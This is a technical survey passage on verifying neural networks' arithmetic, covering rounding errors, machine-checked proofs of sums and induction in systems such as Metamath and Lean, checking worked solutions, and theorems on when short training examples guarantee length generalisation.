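Most of these proofs treat weights and scores as exact real or rational numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. This rounding means that even addition is not associative. In the 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, while adding 2 gives 16,777,218.

If rounding changes each score by at most δ, it cannot change the answer when the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than 2δ. The lead of 0.0015 for a single frequency modulo 113 is far greater than the usual rounding errors of 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. But many developers train models in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which rounds the best wrong answer's score of 0.9985 to 1, so it ties with the correct one. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic could therefore show that this network always adds correctly,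 even though the program could still get a sum wrong.

To account for rounding, Gross and colleagues describe bounding how much it can affect the verifier's result and the network's measured accuracy, then subtracting both bounds from b. They left these calculations to future work. Somani verified the circuit with exact fractions and compared its scores with those of the running program. The largest difference measured was about 10⁻⁸, but this is not a proven bound.

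TorchLean comes closest to covering the rounded network. It defines 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit, and George and colleagues proved that the basic operations round correctly when no value overflows. One step in designing the controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary software and 1,212 seconds with the bit-level definition. For the 30 digit-recognition problems, George and colleagues used Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, which Lean's proof-checking core cannot analyze. The proofs also don't cover calculations on a graphics processor, so users have to assume or test that the hardware matches the definition.

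George and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard (2020), who exploited rounding errors to refute claims that networks had been verified as robust. Running the network on all 12,769 pairs avoids this problem on the computer used, because it tests the rounded calculation directly.

### Why these bounds stop at the tested size

A network that adds modulo 113 has number tokens only for 0 to 112, so its weights don't determine what it would do with a larger number. Its correct answers match ordinary addition only when the sum is below 113, which is true of 6,441 of the 12,769 pairs. For example, the correct answer for 60 + 60 is 7.

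Such a network could compute the digit to write in each column of a longer sum, since that digit is the column's total modulo 10, but it could not compute the carry from the circle alone. Totals of 5 and 15 are at the same point on the circle, so the network would need another way to compute whether the total reached 10 and to pass the result to the next column.

A rule that finds the maximum correctly for one input length can fail at the next. Gross and colleagues trained separate networks to find the maximum of 4, 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and each accuracy guarantee holds for one length. In a network for four numbers, a 40 gets 53% of the attention against three 39s, and the network answers 40. With a fifth position and the same weighting, the 40 would get only 46% against four 39s, and the network would answer 39.

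## Arithmetic written as formal proof and checked by machine

A proof about a network's weights covers a limited range of inputs and stops applying if the network is trained further. A formal proof of a sum doesn't refer to the network, so neither limit applies to it. The network writes the proof, and a small program checks every step. If that program is correct, it will reject any supposed proof of a false statement, even when the network is unreliable.

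That program is the kernel of the proof assistant, and errors in the rest of the software don't make the result less reliable. In Metamath, every proof step takes an axiom or an earlier theorem and substitutes expressions for its variables. Polu and Sutskever (2020) write in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* that a few hundred lines of code can check such steps. They wrote their own kernel in Python and could also export proofs to existing Metamath checkers to be checked again. Peano Lab keeps even its library of theorems outside the kernel. When a new proof uses an earlier theorem, an untrusted program copies the earlier proof into the new one, and the kernel checks the combined proof from the axioms.

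A kernel can have flaws. *Peano* (Poesia and Goodman, 2022) describes a proof language in which every object has a type, such as "natural number", and the type of all types belongs to itself. This leads to Girard's paradox, a contradiction from which every statement follows, including 0 = 1. Poesia and Goodman considered the flaw harmless in their experiments and noted that Lean and Coq avoid it with an infinite sequence of types.

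Peano Lab can export a theorem to Lean with the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean only issues a warning about this, so an automatic checker of a network's Lean files has to reject any file that relies on "sorry".

### A proof of one sum and a proof of all of them

The difference between calculation and induction is easiest to see in two proofs of nearly the same equation. Call the two defining equations of addition A1 (x + 0 = x) and A2 (x + S(y) = S(x + y)). The first proof shows that 0 + 2 = 2, with 2 written as S(S(0)):

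```
1.  0 + S(S(0)) = S(0 + S(0))     A2
2.  0 + S(0) = S(0 + 0)           A2
3.  0 + 0 = 0                     A1
4.  0 + S(0) = S(0)               put line 3 into line 2
5.  0 + S(S(0)) = S(S(0))         put line 4 into line 1
```

The second proof is the familiar induction for 0 + n = n, here in numbered lines:

```
1.  0 + 0 = 0                     A1
2.  suppose that 0 + n = n
3.  0 + S(n) = S(0 + n)           A2
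4.  0 + S(n) = S(n)               put line 2 into line 3
5.  for all n, if 0 + n = n then 0 + S(n) = S(n)     lines 2 to 4
6.  for all n, 0 + n = n          induction from lines 1 and 5
```

The first proof only unfolds definitions, and a version for 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 would use A2 a thousand times. The second proof is one line longer than the first but covers every number. Its lines 3 and 4 contain the reasoning that the first proof repeats for each successor, and line 6 makes the repetition unnecessary.

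The kernel has to check that line 6 is a valid use of induction. Peano Lab's kernel itself substitutes 0 and then a successor for n in the formula 0 + n = n, and checks that the proof establishes both resulting formulas. If the software that builds the proof confuses two variables, the kernel rejects the proof.

Finding an inductive proof takes more than calculation, because the prover has to choose a variable for the induction and may need to prove other theorems first. Peano Lab's documentation recommends the variable that the defining equations recurse on, which for addition is the one on the right. In a proof of n + m = m + n by induction on m, A2 rewrites n + S(m) as S(n + m), but no axiom applies to S(m) + n while n is a variable. The proof therefore needs the lemma S(m) + n = S(m + n), which also requires induction.

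### Why the notation for numbers matters

Proofs that use A2 once per successor grow with the value of the second operand. A proof of 58 + 67 = 125 uses it 67 times, and a proof for two ten-digit numbers may use it almost ten billion times. Larger numbers also make each line longer, because 67 is written with 67 copies of S.

Carneiro (2015) began the work in *Arithmetic in Metamath, Case Study* when Metamath's main library had names only for the numbers from 0 to 10, so the string "11" had no meaning in it. He wanted to derive calculations from the axioms without trusting a computer's arithmetic, so he proved lemmas that work on columns of digits. He chose base 4, in which a number is either a digit from 0 to 3 or of the form 4a + b, where b is such a digit. The largest product of two digits is then 9, so the existing facts about small numbers were enough.

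Addition needs one lemma for a column without a carry and one for a column with a carry. Suppose m = 4a + b and n = 4c + d.

- If b + d = f, where f is less than 4, and a + c = e, then m + n = 4e + f.
- If b + d = 4 + f and (a + c) + 1 = e, then m + n = 4e + f.

For 7 + 6, the operands are 4·1 + 3 and 4·1 + 2. Adding the last digits gives 3 + 2 = 4 + 1, and adding the other digits and the carry gives (1 + 1) + 1 = 3, so the sum is 4·3 + 1, or 13. For longer numbers, a, c and e have several digits, and the proof applies the lemmas to them in turn. Carneiro showed by induction that this procedure produces a proof of every true sum. The kernel needs no new rules, because the lemmas are theorems it has already checked.

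The number of proof steps now grows in proportion to the number of digits for addition, and to the square of the number of digits for school multiplication. Checking each step takes almost the same time regardless of the proof's length. A proof can also start from a result that would be hard to find. For example, proving that 91 divided by 7 is 13 only requires checking that 7·13 = 91.

Carneiro developed the lemmas to prove that numbers such as 4,001 are prime, as part of a proof that there is always a prime between a number and its double. His calculation for 4,001 could involve products of up to about 16 million. A product that large has about 12 digits in base 4 but would need about 16 million symbols if written with successors.

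Polu and Sutskever later wrote programs that generate Metamath proofs using column lemmas. Their addition proofs averaged 19 steps for numbers of up to 3 digits, 48 for up to 9 digits and 94 for up to 18 digits, or about five more steps per digit. Division proofs took 13, 93 and 292 steps for the same sizes, so doubling the number of digits from 9 to 18 roughly tripled the length. Even 48 steps is a lot for a calculation that other proof assistants do with a single command, and a neural prover has to get every step right.

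### Neural provers on particular sums

Polu and Sutskever's prover, GPT-f, was an early attempt to have a language model write such proofs. They trained transformers on about 3 million proof steps from Metamath's library of 38,000 proofs. Given a goal, the model writes the statement of a theorem to apply, without its name, and the expressions to substitute for its variables. The theorem's remaining conditions become new goals.

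To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for instance, the model can use the rule that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. It has to supply the middle expression, 4 + 1, which doesn't appear in the goal. This leaves two goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is the definition of 5, so it needs no further proof. Polu and Sutskever saw inventing such expressions as the main thing a language model could add to older provers.

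A search program samples 32 possible steps for a goal, discards those that the kernel rejects, and continues with the goals that the model considers most promising. It explores up to 128 goals per attempt and makes four attempts per theorem. The following are percentages of 100 new statements of each kind that two sizes of model proved:

| Training | 9-digit addition, 160 million parameters | 9-digit addition, 700 million parameters | 9-digit division, 700 million parameters |
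|---|---|---|---|
| Library proofs only | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| With 100 generated proofs of each kind | 78 | 76 | 32 |
| After one round of learning from searches | 87 | 90 | 40 |
| After two rounds | 90 | 92 | 47 |

A hundred examples made a large difference to addition, where the larger model had no clear advantage. These figures differ in meaning from the accuracy of a model that writes sums, because the statement already contains the correct total and the model has to justify it rather than find it. A failed search leaves the user with no proof, rather than a proof of a wrong total. The 92% therefore measures how often the system is useful, and every proof it produces is as reliable as the kernel.

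In *Towards Finding Longer Proofs* (2019), Zombori, Csiszárik and colleagues had earlier tested whether a network could learn to write long proofs from a very short one. They used a fragment of Robinson arithmetic, which has successors, addition and multiplication but no induction. It can prove particular sums, but not general laws such as 0 + n = n. Their network chose which axiom to apply at each step, without backtracking, and had 100 attempts of 60 seconds at each problem.

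| The one training theorem | Test problems | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| 1·1 = 1 | Sums and products of two numbers below 30 | 100% |
| 1·1·1 = 1 | Values of expressions with three operations on numbers below 10 | 71% |
| 1·1·1 + 1 = 1·1 + 0 + 1 | Equality of two such expressions, with numbers from 2 to 9 | 37% |

The proof of 1·1 = 1 takes nine steps, while the proofs of the first group of test problems averaged 368. The short proof is still a good example to learn from, because it uses both defining equations for addition and both for multiplication. Proofs about larger numbers apply these equations more often. Larger numbers are also longer expressions in successor notation, so generalising to them means handling both greater length and greater magnitude. The proof of ((8 + 5)·8)·5 = 520 takes more than 16,000 steps in this system.

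The last group was harder because the prover has to calculate one side of the equation and then switch to the other. The network's input added to the difficulty because it originally ignored the order of a function's arguments, so A = B and B = A looked the same although they require different steps. Zombori and colleagues changed the input to include the order.

Ordinary software may be a better choice for particular sums. Zombori and colleagues compared established provers with a version of their system trained without any example proofs. Their system proved 100%, 84% and 51% of the problems in the three groups, while Vampire, a leading prover with human-designed strategies, proved 60%, 40% and 34%. But one mode of E, another such prover, solved every problem. It detected automatically that all the arithmetic equations could be applied from left to right, which reduces each expression to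 a number without any search. Carneiro's procedure also writes a proof of any sum directly. A network is more useful where no such procedure exists, and theorems that need induction are the usual examples.

### Machine-written inductive proofs

Poesia and Goodman's Peano system was a step toward a prover that learns without human examples. They designed its language to allow only finitely many steps at any point, so a network can choose from a list instead of composing each step. They tested it on five sections of beginning algebra from Khan Academy, an educational website. A network trained by reinforcement learning, in which successful attempts guide later choices, mastered only the first two sections. Even x + 1 = 2 was difficult, because random choices would find its shortest solution about once in 10¹² attempts. After the system learned to combine frequent sequences of steps into single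 actions, it solved problems from all five sections.

Peano does not prove the arithmetic in these solutions. When a step needs 8 − 5 = 3, it calls an ordinary calculating program and accepts the answer as an axiom, so the checked proof guarantees the algebra only if that program is right. Poesia and Goodman chose this approach to concentrate on algebra, and acknowledge that a full formalisation would break the calculation into smaller steps.

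*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) then introduced Minimo, a system given the Peano axioms, including induction, but no proofs or theorems. A randomly initialized transformer with about 8.5 million parameters both proposed statements and guided the search for their proofs. Restrictions on each symbol it wrote made every finished statement grammatical, but not necessarily true. The researchers ran five rounds of 200 proposed statements each and trained the network on the results.

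As a separate test, they used ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to write proofs in Lean. Six of the ten statements follow from the axioms by calculation or substitution. The other four need induction: 0 + n = n, 0·m = 0, the associativity of addition, and S(n) + m = S(n + m). Only the final version of Minimo's arithmetic prover found a proof of the last one, which is the lemma that commutativity depends on. With its redundant lines removed, the proof is:

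```
Base step:    S(x) + 0 = S(x) = S(x + 0)
Suppose:      S(x) + y = S(x + y)
Then:         x + S(y) = S(x + y) = S(x) + y
So:           S(x) + S(y) = S(S(x) + y) = S(x + S(y))
```

The prover chose the right variable and used the assumption in a non-obvious way to replace S(x) + y with x + S(y). Its induction step took 12 lines, compared with 7 in a proof by the researchers, and one of those lines is just x + S(y) = x + S(y). The result still holds for numbers of any size. The network that found it is slightly smaller than the ones Lee and colleagues trained to add, and nobody tested whether it could add long numbers itself.

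Minimo cannot yet build a theory this way because it starts every proof from the axioms and doesn't keep its theorems for later use. The researchers therefore chose ten test levels that don't rely on earlier lemmas, which ruled out theorems such as commutativity. Without lemmas, proofs can be exponentially longer, and they soon become too long for a search to find. The longest proof of Minimo's own arithmetic statements grew from four steps in the first round to seven in the last. Its harder statements were often just more complicated.

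Much larger language models can write inductive proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, as GPT-6 Astra did for the tables of Papazov and colleagues. People had to check those proofs, so the result depends on how carefully they did so. A kernel could check a formal version in full, although someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement describes the right tables.

### Training on the checker's verdict

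A kernel can check any number of proof attempts without human help, so researchers can use its results to train the prover. Polu and Sutskever did this by running GPT-f on the theorems in its training set. They added newly found proofs to the training data and labelled every intermediate goal according to whether the search had proved it. The model learned to predict these labels, and the next search used its predictions to decide which goals to try first.

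The larger model's success rate on theorems from the whole library rose from 42.56% to 47.21% after two rounds. Most of these theorems are not about arithmetic. The model reached only 43.15% with the new proofs alone, so most of its gain came from learning which goals were worth pursuing, which it could also learn from failed searches. For the smaller model, the new proofs alone accounted for more than half of the gain. The method required a lot of computation, about 20,000 hours on graphics processors per round.

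Rewarding a model only when a proof checker accepts its proof is stricter than rewarding it for a correct final answer. A model can reach the right total through two mistakes that cancel out, and training on final answers would reinforce both. The checker's kernel rejects a proof at the first invalid step, but it accepts every valid proof, including those from which the network learns little.

Zombori and colleagues trained their system without example proofs and rewarded shorter proofs more highly, which led it to learn shortcuts that work only on some problems. For example, (1 + 1) + (2·2) = (0 + 2) + 4 can be proved by calculating both sides, but it is shorter to show that 1 + 1 = 0 + 2 and 2·2 = 4, which works only when the parts happen to match. They also used a curriculum in which training starts near the end of a known proof and gradually moves back to the beginning. The curriculum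 helped the network find these shortcuts more efficiently, and its success rate on the hardest group of problems was 3%, compared with 47% without the curriculum. On the second group, which offered fewer such shortcuts, the curriculum raised the rate from 46% to 75%.

A system that chooses its own statements can also succeed by choosing easy ones, so the percentage of accepted proofs is a poor measure of its progress. At first, Minimo proved only about 10% to 20% of its statements, which gave the network little to learn from. The researchers therefore also trained it on theorems proved during failed searches. For example, a search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may still prove 2 + 1 = 3. Without these extra examples, the share of arithmetic statements that the system proved rose sharply, but mainly because the statements became trivial. Many had the conclusion 0 = 0 after irrelevant assumptions.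 With the extra examples, the share eventually fell while the prover got better at the Natural Number Game.

### Checking an ordinary worked solution

Most people ask language models questions and get answers in ordinary language. To check such an answer formally, a program has to translate each line into a statement for a proof assistant or constraints for an SMT solver. Even a perfectly reliable checker can give the wrong verdict on the original answer if the translation is inaccurate, because it checks only the translation.

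Suppose a cook starts with 3 boxes of 12 eggs and has 4 eggs left. Asked how many she used, a model writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 + 4 = 40, so she used 40". Lean will confirm both equations, although the answer should be 32. Checking the arithmetic line by line misses the mistake, which was to add instead of subtract.

The checker can catch this error only if the translation includes the question. Let u be the number of eggs used. The question translates to u + 4 = 3·12, and the model's answer is u = 40. An SMT solver can search for a value of u that satisfies the first equation but not the second, and it will return u = 32. The check now depends on translating "has 4 eggs left" correctly. If the same language model answers the question and translates it, it may misread the phrase the same way both times, and the checker will accept the wrong answer.

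The translator can also choose the wrong kind of number. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 and 7/2 equals 3, because the natural numbers don't include negatives or fractions. If the translator used them for a bank balance, the checker would accept a solution claiming that 3 pounds becomes 0 after a payment of 5 pounds. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion can be proved from them and the checker will accept the proof.

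Translation errors can cause a check to accept wrong solutions or fail to accept correct ones. Suppose that a model solves 800 out of 1,000 problems, and that the translator and checker accept 60% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. They accept 480 correct solutions and 10 wrong ones, so 98% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 80% of all answers. But they fail to accept 320 correct solutions, often because the translation was faulty or the checker could not complete the proof. Higher accuracy among accepted answers is therefore informative only alongside the share of answers accepted.

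Researchers can make translation easier by starting with the formal version. In *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025) wrote arithmetic word problems as logic programs, which consist of given facts and rules for deriving new ones. They paired each possible fact with sentences that express it, then used these pairs to match the lines of a model's solution to formal deductions. Ordinary users' questions don't come with such programs, so this approach is better suited to testing models than to checking everyday answers.

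Their results also show that valid steps need not contribute to the answer. The models became less accurate when the researchers added irrelevant facts to the problems. They usually did better on control problems of the same length without irrelevant facts, so the extra length does not explain the decline. When about half the given facts were irrelevant, about half the intermediate results in the models' solutions were irrelevant too, even in solutions with correct answers. This happened most often when the extra facts mentioned the same person or object as the question. A line-by-line checker would accept these irrelevant steps because they are valid.

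### A program that comes with a proof

A model can write a program that adds and prove it correct for all inputs. The following program adds two lists of digits of the same length, starting with the ones digit. Here, a : A is a list whose first digit is a and whose remaining digits are A, [] is the empty list, and k is the incoming carry.

```
add([], [], k)       =  [k]
add(a : A, b : B, k) =  (t mod 10) : add(A, B, t div 10)
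                        where t = a + b + k
```

Here "t div 10" is the number of whole tens in t. Let V(A) be the number that a list represents, so V([]) = 0 and V(a : A) = a + 10·V(A). The theorem to prove is

V(add(A, B, k)) = V(A) + V(B) + k.

The proof uses the same induction over columns that proves column addition correct. For empty lists, both sides equal k, and each further column preserves the equation because t = (t mod 10) + 10·(t div 10). The theorem therefore holds for lists of every length.

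This theorem still does not fully specify written addition. A program that ignores carries and returns the column totals for 58 + 67 gives [15, 11], whose value is 15 + 10·11 = 125. The program satisfies the theorem, although 15 and 11 are not digits. The specification must also require every item in the result to be less than 10. The carrying program above meets this condition if the inputs are digits and the first carry is 0 or 1, but a checker will not require a proof of this unless the condition is in the specification.

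Mesnard, Marianne and Payet (2026), in *Automated Theorem Proving for Prolog Verification*, found a similar gap in a statement about an addition program in the programming language Prolog. They wanted to prove that whenever the program accepts z as the sum of x and y, it also accepts z as the sum of y and x. This does not hold for all inputs, because the program can also receive inputs that are not numbers. It does hold when x and y are natural numbers built from 0 and the successor operation.

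Mesnard and colleagues produced their proofs with the provers E and Vampire, without a language model. These provers work in first-order logic and had no built-in induction for the program, so the researchers wrote a compiler that derives one suitable induction axiom from each statement. Vampire needed about a minute to prove a lemma that moves a successor from the first number to the second. With this lemma and the fact that x + 0 = x, it proved commutativity in a fraction of a second. The researchers also proved that the program always stops when either the first number or the total is a natural number. This needs a separate proof because a program that never returns a wrong answer could still run forever.

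A language model could write both the program and the proof, and the kernel would check them like any others. The user then runs the program instead of asking the model for sums. The proof guarantees correct sums for numbers of any length that fit in memory, as long as the compiler and hardware execute the program as written. The guarantee doesn't cover the model, which may still add wrongly when it answers by itself or give the program the wrong numbers. Retraining or replacing the model doesn't affect the guarantee, because the program stays the same.

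## Theorems on when short training examples are enough

A theorem about learning could cover every network that a training method produces. For addition, the ideal theorem would give a formula for a training length such that any model of a given complexity that is right on all sums up to that length is also right on every longer sum. A tester would then need to check only the short sums. Researchers have found such formulas for some simple classes of rules, but in 2026 they proved that no algorithm can calculate such a length for a class that closely matches transformers.

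### Tasks that suit a transformer

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tried to predict which tasks a transformer trained on short inputs will also do correctly on longer ones. They used RASP, a programming language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do, such as changing each token separately or collecting information from earlier tokens. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In their version, RASP-L, a program can only compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, not do calculations such as halving a position. A network trained on inputs of 20 tokens might learn position vectors that support halving, but those vectors would probably not work for 50 tokens.

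According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs when three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length. The task must have a short RASP-L program. The training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails on longer inputs.

Counting meets all three conditions. Given "2 5 >", the model has to write "2 3 4 5", and a short program can do this by adding 1 to the last number until it reaches the limit. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalise at all, presumably because a shortcut tied to that length fitted the data equally well.

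Whether addition meets the conditions depends on how one writes the sum. Index hints are matching letters in front of corresponding digits.

| Format | RASP-L program | Longer sums |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | None known | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Index hints, highest digit first | Long | Success on random sums, failure on the longest carry chains |
| Index hints, lowest digit first | Short | Success on both |

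Without the hints, the program would have to calculate positions to find the two digits of a column, and RASP-L does not allow this. Writing the lowest digit first simplifies the carries, which shortens the program further. With the hints and this digit order, most models trained on more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums in which a carry passes through every column. Models that wrote the highest digit first solved such sums only after Zhou, Bradley and colleagues changed the training data so that carry chains of every length were equally common, which fits the condition about varied data. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a RASP-L program for one step of addition and trains a transformer that repeats its layers as often as the problem requires.

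The conjecture is a rule of thumb. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues do not claim that a trained network's weights resemble the program, and they expect accuracy to fall off eventually because training is noisy and computers round numbers. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe and colleagues doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn. They expect a large, randomly initialised transformer to mix many computations chaotically, at least until it finds one that improves its predictions. The lack of a known program for a task also does not show that none exists, and nobody had defined RASP-L precisely enough to prove that a program is impossible.

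### A program that only counts

C-RASP is a related language with an exact definition. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, add and subtract such counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not".

This is enough to check a binary sum. Suppose that each symbol of the text is one column, consisting of a bit from each operand and a bit of the answer, and that the lowest column comes first. The sum 3 + 1 = 4, or 011 + 001 = 100, becomes the three symbols 110, 100, 001. In the following program, # counts the columns up to and including the current one:

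```
out      :=  this column is 010, 100, 110 or 111
K        :=  #[110] − #[001]
wrong    :=  (out and K ≠ 1) or (not out and K ≠ 0)
correct  :=  #[wrong] = 0 and K = 0
```

In a correct sum, the columns listed in the first line are the ones that output a carry of 1. Column 110 creates a carry without receiving one, and column 001 absorbs the carry it receives. Every other column passes on what it received, so K equals the carry. In the example, K is 1, 1, 0, which matches "out" in all three columns, and no carry is left at the end. Induction over the columns proves that the program is correct for sums of every length.

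The program has depth two because its last line counts columns that it identified using other counts. Depth corresponds to the number of layers in a transformer.

### A guarantee with no date

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each context length n, the learner receives the correct outputs for all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. It then chooses a transformer that reproduces them exactly and has a penalty within 1/n of the lowest possible value. The penalty grows with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and how strongly attention depends on the distance between positions. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then for all context lengths beyond some N₀, any transformer the learner chooses is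 correct on every input that fits its context.

The proof works by elimination. A C-RASP program corresponds to a single transformer-like object that works at every length, so the penalty never has to exceed a fixed limit. Only finitely many algorithms stay below that limit. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input, and the learner discards it when the training data reaches that input's length. Once the training data reaches length N₀, only correct algorithms remain. But the proof gives no way to calculate N₀, so a user can't tell whether the training examples are long enough.

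The learner also differs from real training. It sees every input up to the training length, fits them all perfectly and nearly minimizes a penalty, while real training uses a sample of inputs, adjusts the model gradually and has no such penalty. The transformers' internal values are exact, apart from rounding in the attention calculation, and their attention scores grow with the logarithm of the input length. Their algorithm must not depend on where in the context a problem starts. The theorem covers transformers with absolute positional encodings or none, but not those with coupled positions, which allowed trained models to reach 200 digits.

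The guarantee covers checking sums written in columns, even without a positional encoding, but not ordinary addition. To prove that addition is excluded, Huang and colleagues split the text between two people. For any task the theorem covers, the person with the first half can send the other a short message that is enough to calculate everything the transformer does in the second half. The message grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so doubling the text adds a fixed number of bits. For addition, the message would have to convey the operand digits in the first half, and doubling the text doubles the number of those digits. A transformer therefore needs more layers, larger weights or higher precision as the numbers it adds in the ordinary format get longer. The theorem doesn't rule out that a transformer trained on such sums with n/2 digits could generalise to n digits.

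Writing down the answer bits matters in the column format too. Without them, a column is 11, 00 or mixed (01 or 10), and a mixed column passes on whatever carry comes in. A carry leaves the final column exactly when the last column that is not mixed is 11. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program recognises this pattern, even if the program can use repeating patterns of positions and look at nearby positions.

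They also tested the theory on 17 simple formal languages, each a set of strings that a model had to learn to recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols generalised to inputs of 101 to 150 symbols on the 13 languages, but failed to on the other four. The researchers chose the training settings using performance at lengths below 100, so the models had some help from inputs longer than those they trained on.

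*Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses this theory to explain why transformers have trouble with longer sums. If every increase in length requires a larger network or larger weights, training that favours simple solutions will produce one that fits only the lengths in the training data. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extended language that also allows the vocabulary to grow and has a similar guarantee, again for an idealised learner.

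### Length complexity

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) is about the missing number N₀. It starts from a theorem that Gold published in 1967. Suppose a learner goes through a list of all candidate rules and always returns the first one that fits the data. If it receives all inputs up to greater and greater lengths, it will eventually settle on the right rule. This holds for almost any class of rules that a computer can list, including many that transformers fail to learn in practice, so the theorem gives little information about how much data is enough.

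Chen and colleagues therefore define the length complexity of a class of rules. For the class of all rules up to a given size, it is the smallest length L such that any two different rules disagree on some input no longer than L. Training inputs shorter than L are not enough in the worst case, because two different rules could fit them equally well and no learner could tell which was right. Given all inputs up to length L, a learner that picks the simplest consistent rule always succeeds, because every wrong rule that is at least as simple as the right one fails on some of those inputs.

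The length complexity of finite automata has a simple formula. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. For automata with at most n states, inputs of up to 2n − 2 symbols are enough. To prove this, we take two such automata, which have at most 2n states in total, and sort their states into two groups, accepting and rejecting. We then repeatedly split any group whose members lead to different groups after one more symbol. Each round adds at least one group until a round changes nothing, and then no later round can change anything. There can be at most 2n groups, so the process ends after at most 2n − 2 rounds. If the two starting states are still in the same group, the automata agree on every string.

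Checking a binary sum in columns takes three states.

| State | Columns that lead to carry 0 | Columns that lead to carry 1 | Columns that lead to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry 0 | 000, 011, 101 | 110 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |
| Carry 1 | 001 | 010, 100, 111 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| Reject | none | none | all |

The automaton starts with carry 0 and accepts if it ends there. With n = 3, the formula gives four columns. There are eight possible columns, so the number of strings with at most four columns is

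1 + 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 = 4,681.

Of the 4,681 labelled strings, 186 are correct sums, counting the empty string. There are about 2.3 × 10¹² ways to fill in a three-state automaton with a fixed starting state, and the labelled strings rule out every one that would make a mistake on a longer sum. Chen and colleagues state their results for strings of 0s and 1s, but the argument about groups works for any set of symbols.

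The guarantee holds only if the automaton is limited to three states. An automaton with nine states can check sums correctly up to four columns and reject everything longer, and it would still pass all 4,681 tests. A learner that prefers the simplest rule would choose the right automaton, but nobody could confirm that from the data alone. The user also has to know a limit on the size of the true rule. Chen and colleagues show that without such a limit, a learner cannot determine when to stop, even for rules that accept only a finite number of strings.

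The formula therefore helps little with a trained network whose size as an automaton is unknown or huge. The LSTM that controlled the recursive addition program could have up to 2³²⁷⁶⁸ internal states. Treated as an ordinary automaton, it could agree with the three-state checker on every problem of up to about 2³²⁷⁶⁸ columns and then fail on a longer one. Because the LSTM's state was reset between calls, checking two columns was enough.

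### When a formula can exist

Chen and colleagues proved that the length complexity of a class has a computable upper bound exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule. If the bound is computable, an algorithm can compare two rules by running both on every input up to that length. Conversely, if an algorithm can decide equality, it can be used to compute a bound for descriptions up to a given size. One lists all pairs of these descriptions, discards the equal pairs, and finds the shortest input that separates each remaining pair. The length of the longest of these inputs is the bound.

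Context-free grammars describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of these grammars, whether the two generate the same strings. For each grammar size, checking all strings up to some length is enough to settle the question, but no algorithm can compute an upper limit on that length for every size.

Chen and colleagues found bounds on the training length needed for restricted classes of C-RASP programs. In the one-layer class, a rule compares the number of 1s in a text with a fixed proportion of the text's length plus a constant. If the constants are whole numbers no larger than T, a training length of order T² is enough. For a restricted class of two-layer programs with K counting conditions in the first layer, the bound is T raised to a power proportional to K.

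The theorems assume a learner with unlimited computing time and correct labels for every string up to the training length. Even finding the smallest automaton that fits given data is intractable in general, and nobody has shown that training a transformer finds the simplest rule. The theorems also apply only to accepting or rejecting a finished text, which for addition means checking a sum rather than writing one.

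### Diophantine equations and depth two

In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues settled the general case by proving that C-RASP has no computable length bound, even for programs of depth two. They did this by writing Diophantine equations, which are equations to be solved in whole numbers, as texts. Any such equation can be broken up into small ones of the form x = c, x + y = z and x·y = z. Yuri Matiyasevich had shown that no algorithm can decide for every Diophantine equation whether it has a solution.

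The number of times a letter occurs in a text represents the value of a variable. A C-RASP program can check x + y = z directly, by comparing the number of x's and y's with the number of z's. Multiplication needs a more elaborate text with extra letters Y and Z. For 3·2 = 6, the text is

xxx zzzy ZZZY zzzy ZZZY

without the spaces. It contains three x's, two y's and six z's. The program checks that y and Y alternate and that the other letters come in the right order. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. These conditions force every block to have the same length as the row of x's, so the number of z's must be the product.

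The text encodes a whole system with one such section for each small equation and a separator between sections. The program also checks that each variable has the same value in every section where it occurs, so it accepts at least one text if and only if the equations have a solution. An algorithm that decided whether two C-RASP programs are equal could compare this program with one that rejects everything to decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. Since that is impossible, the result of Chen and colleagues rules out a computable length bound.

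The shortest text that distinguishes two short programs can be very long. For example, the smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y above 0 has x = 1,766,319,049. A program for this equation is short, but any text it accepts must contain one letter for each unit of x², or more than 3 × 10¹⁸ letters. On all shorter texts, the program gives the same answer as one that rejects everything. For Diophantine equations in general, the length of the shortest accepted text can grow faster than any function a computer can calculate.

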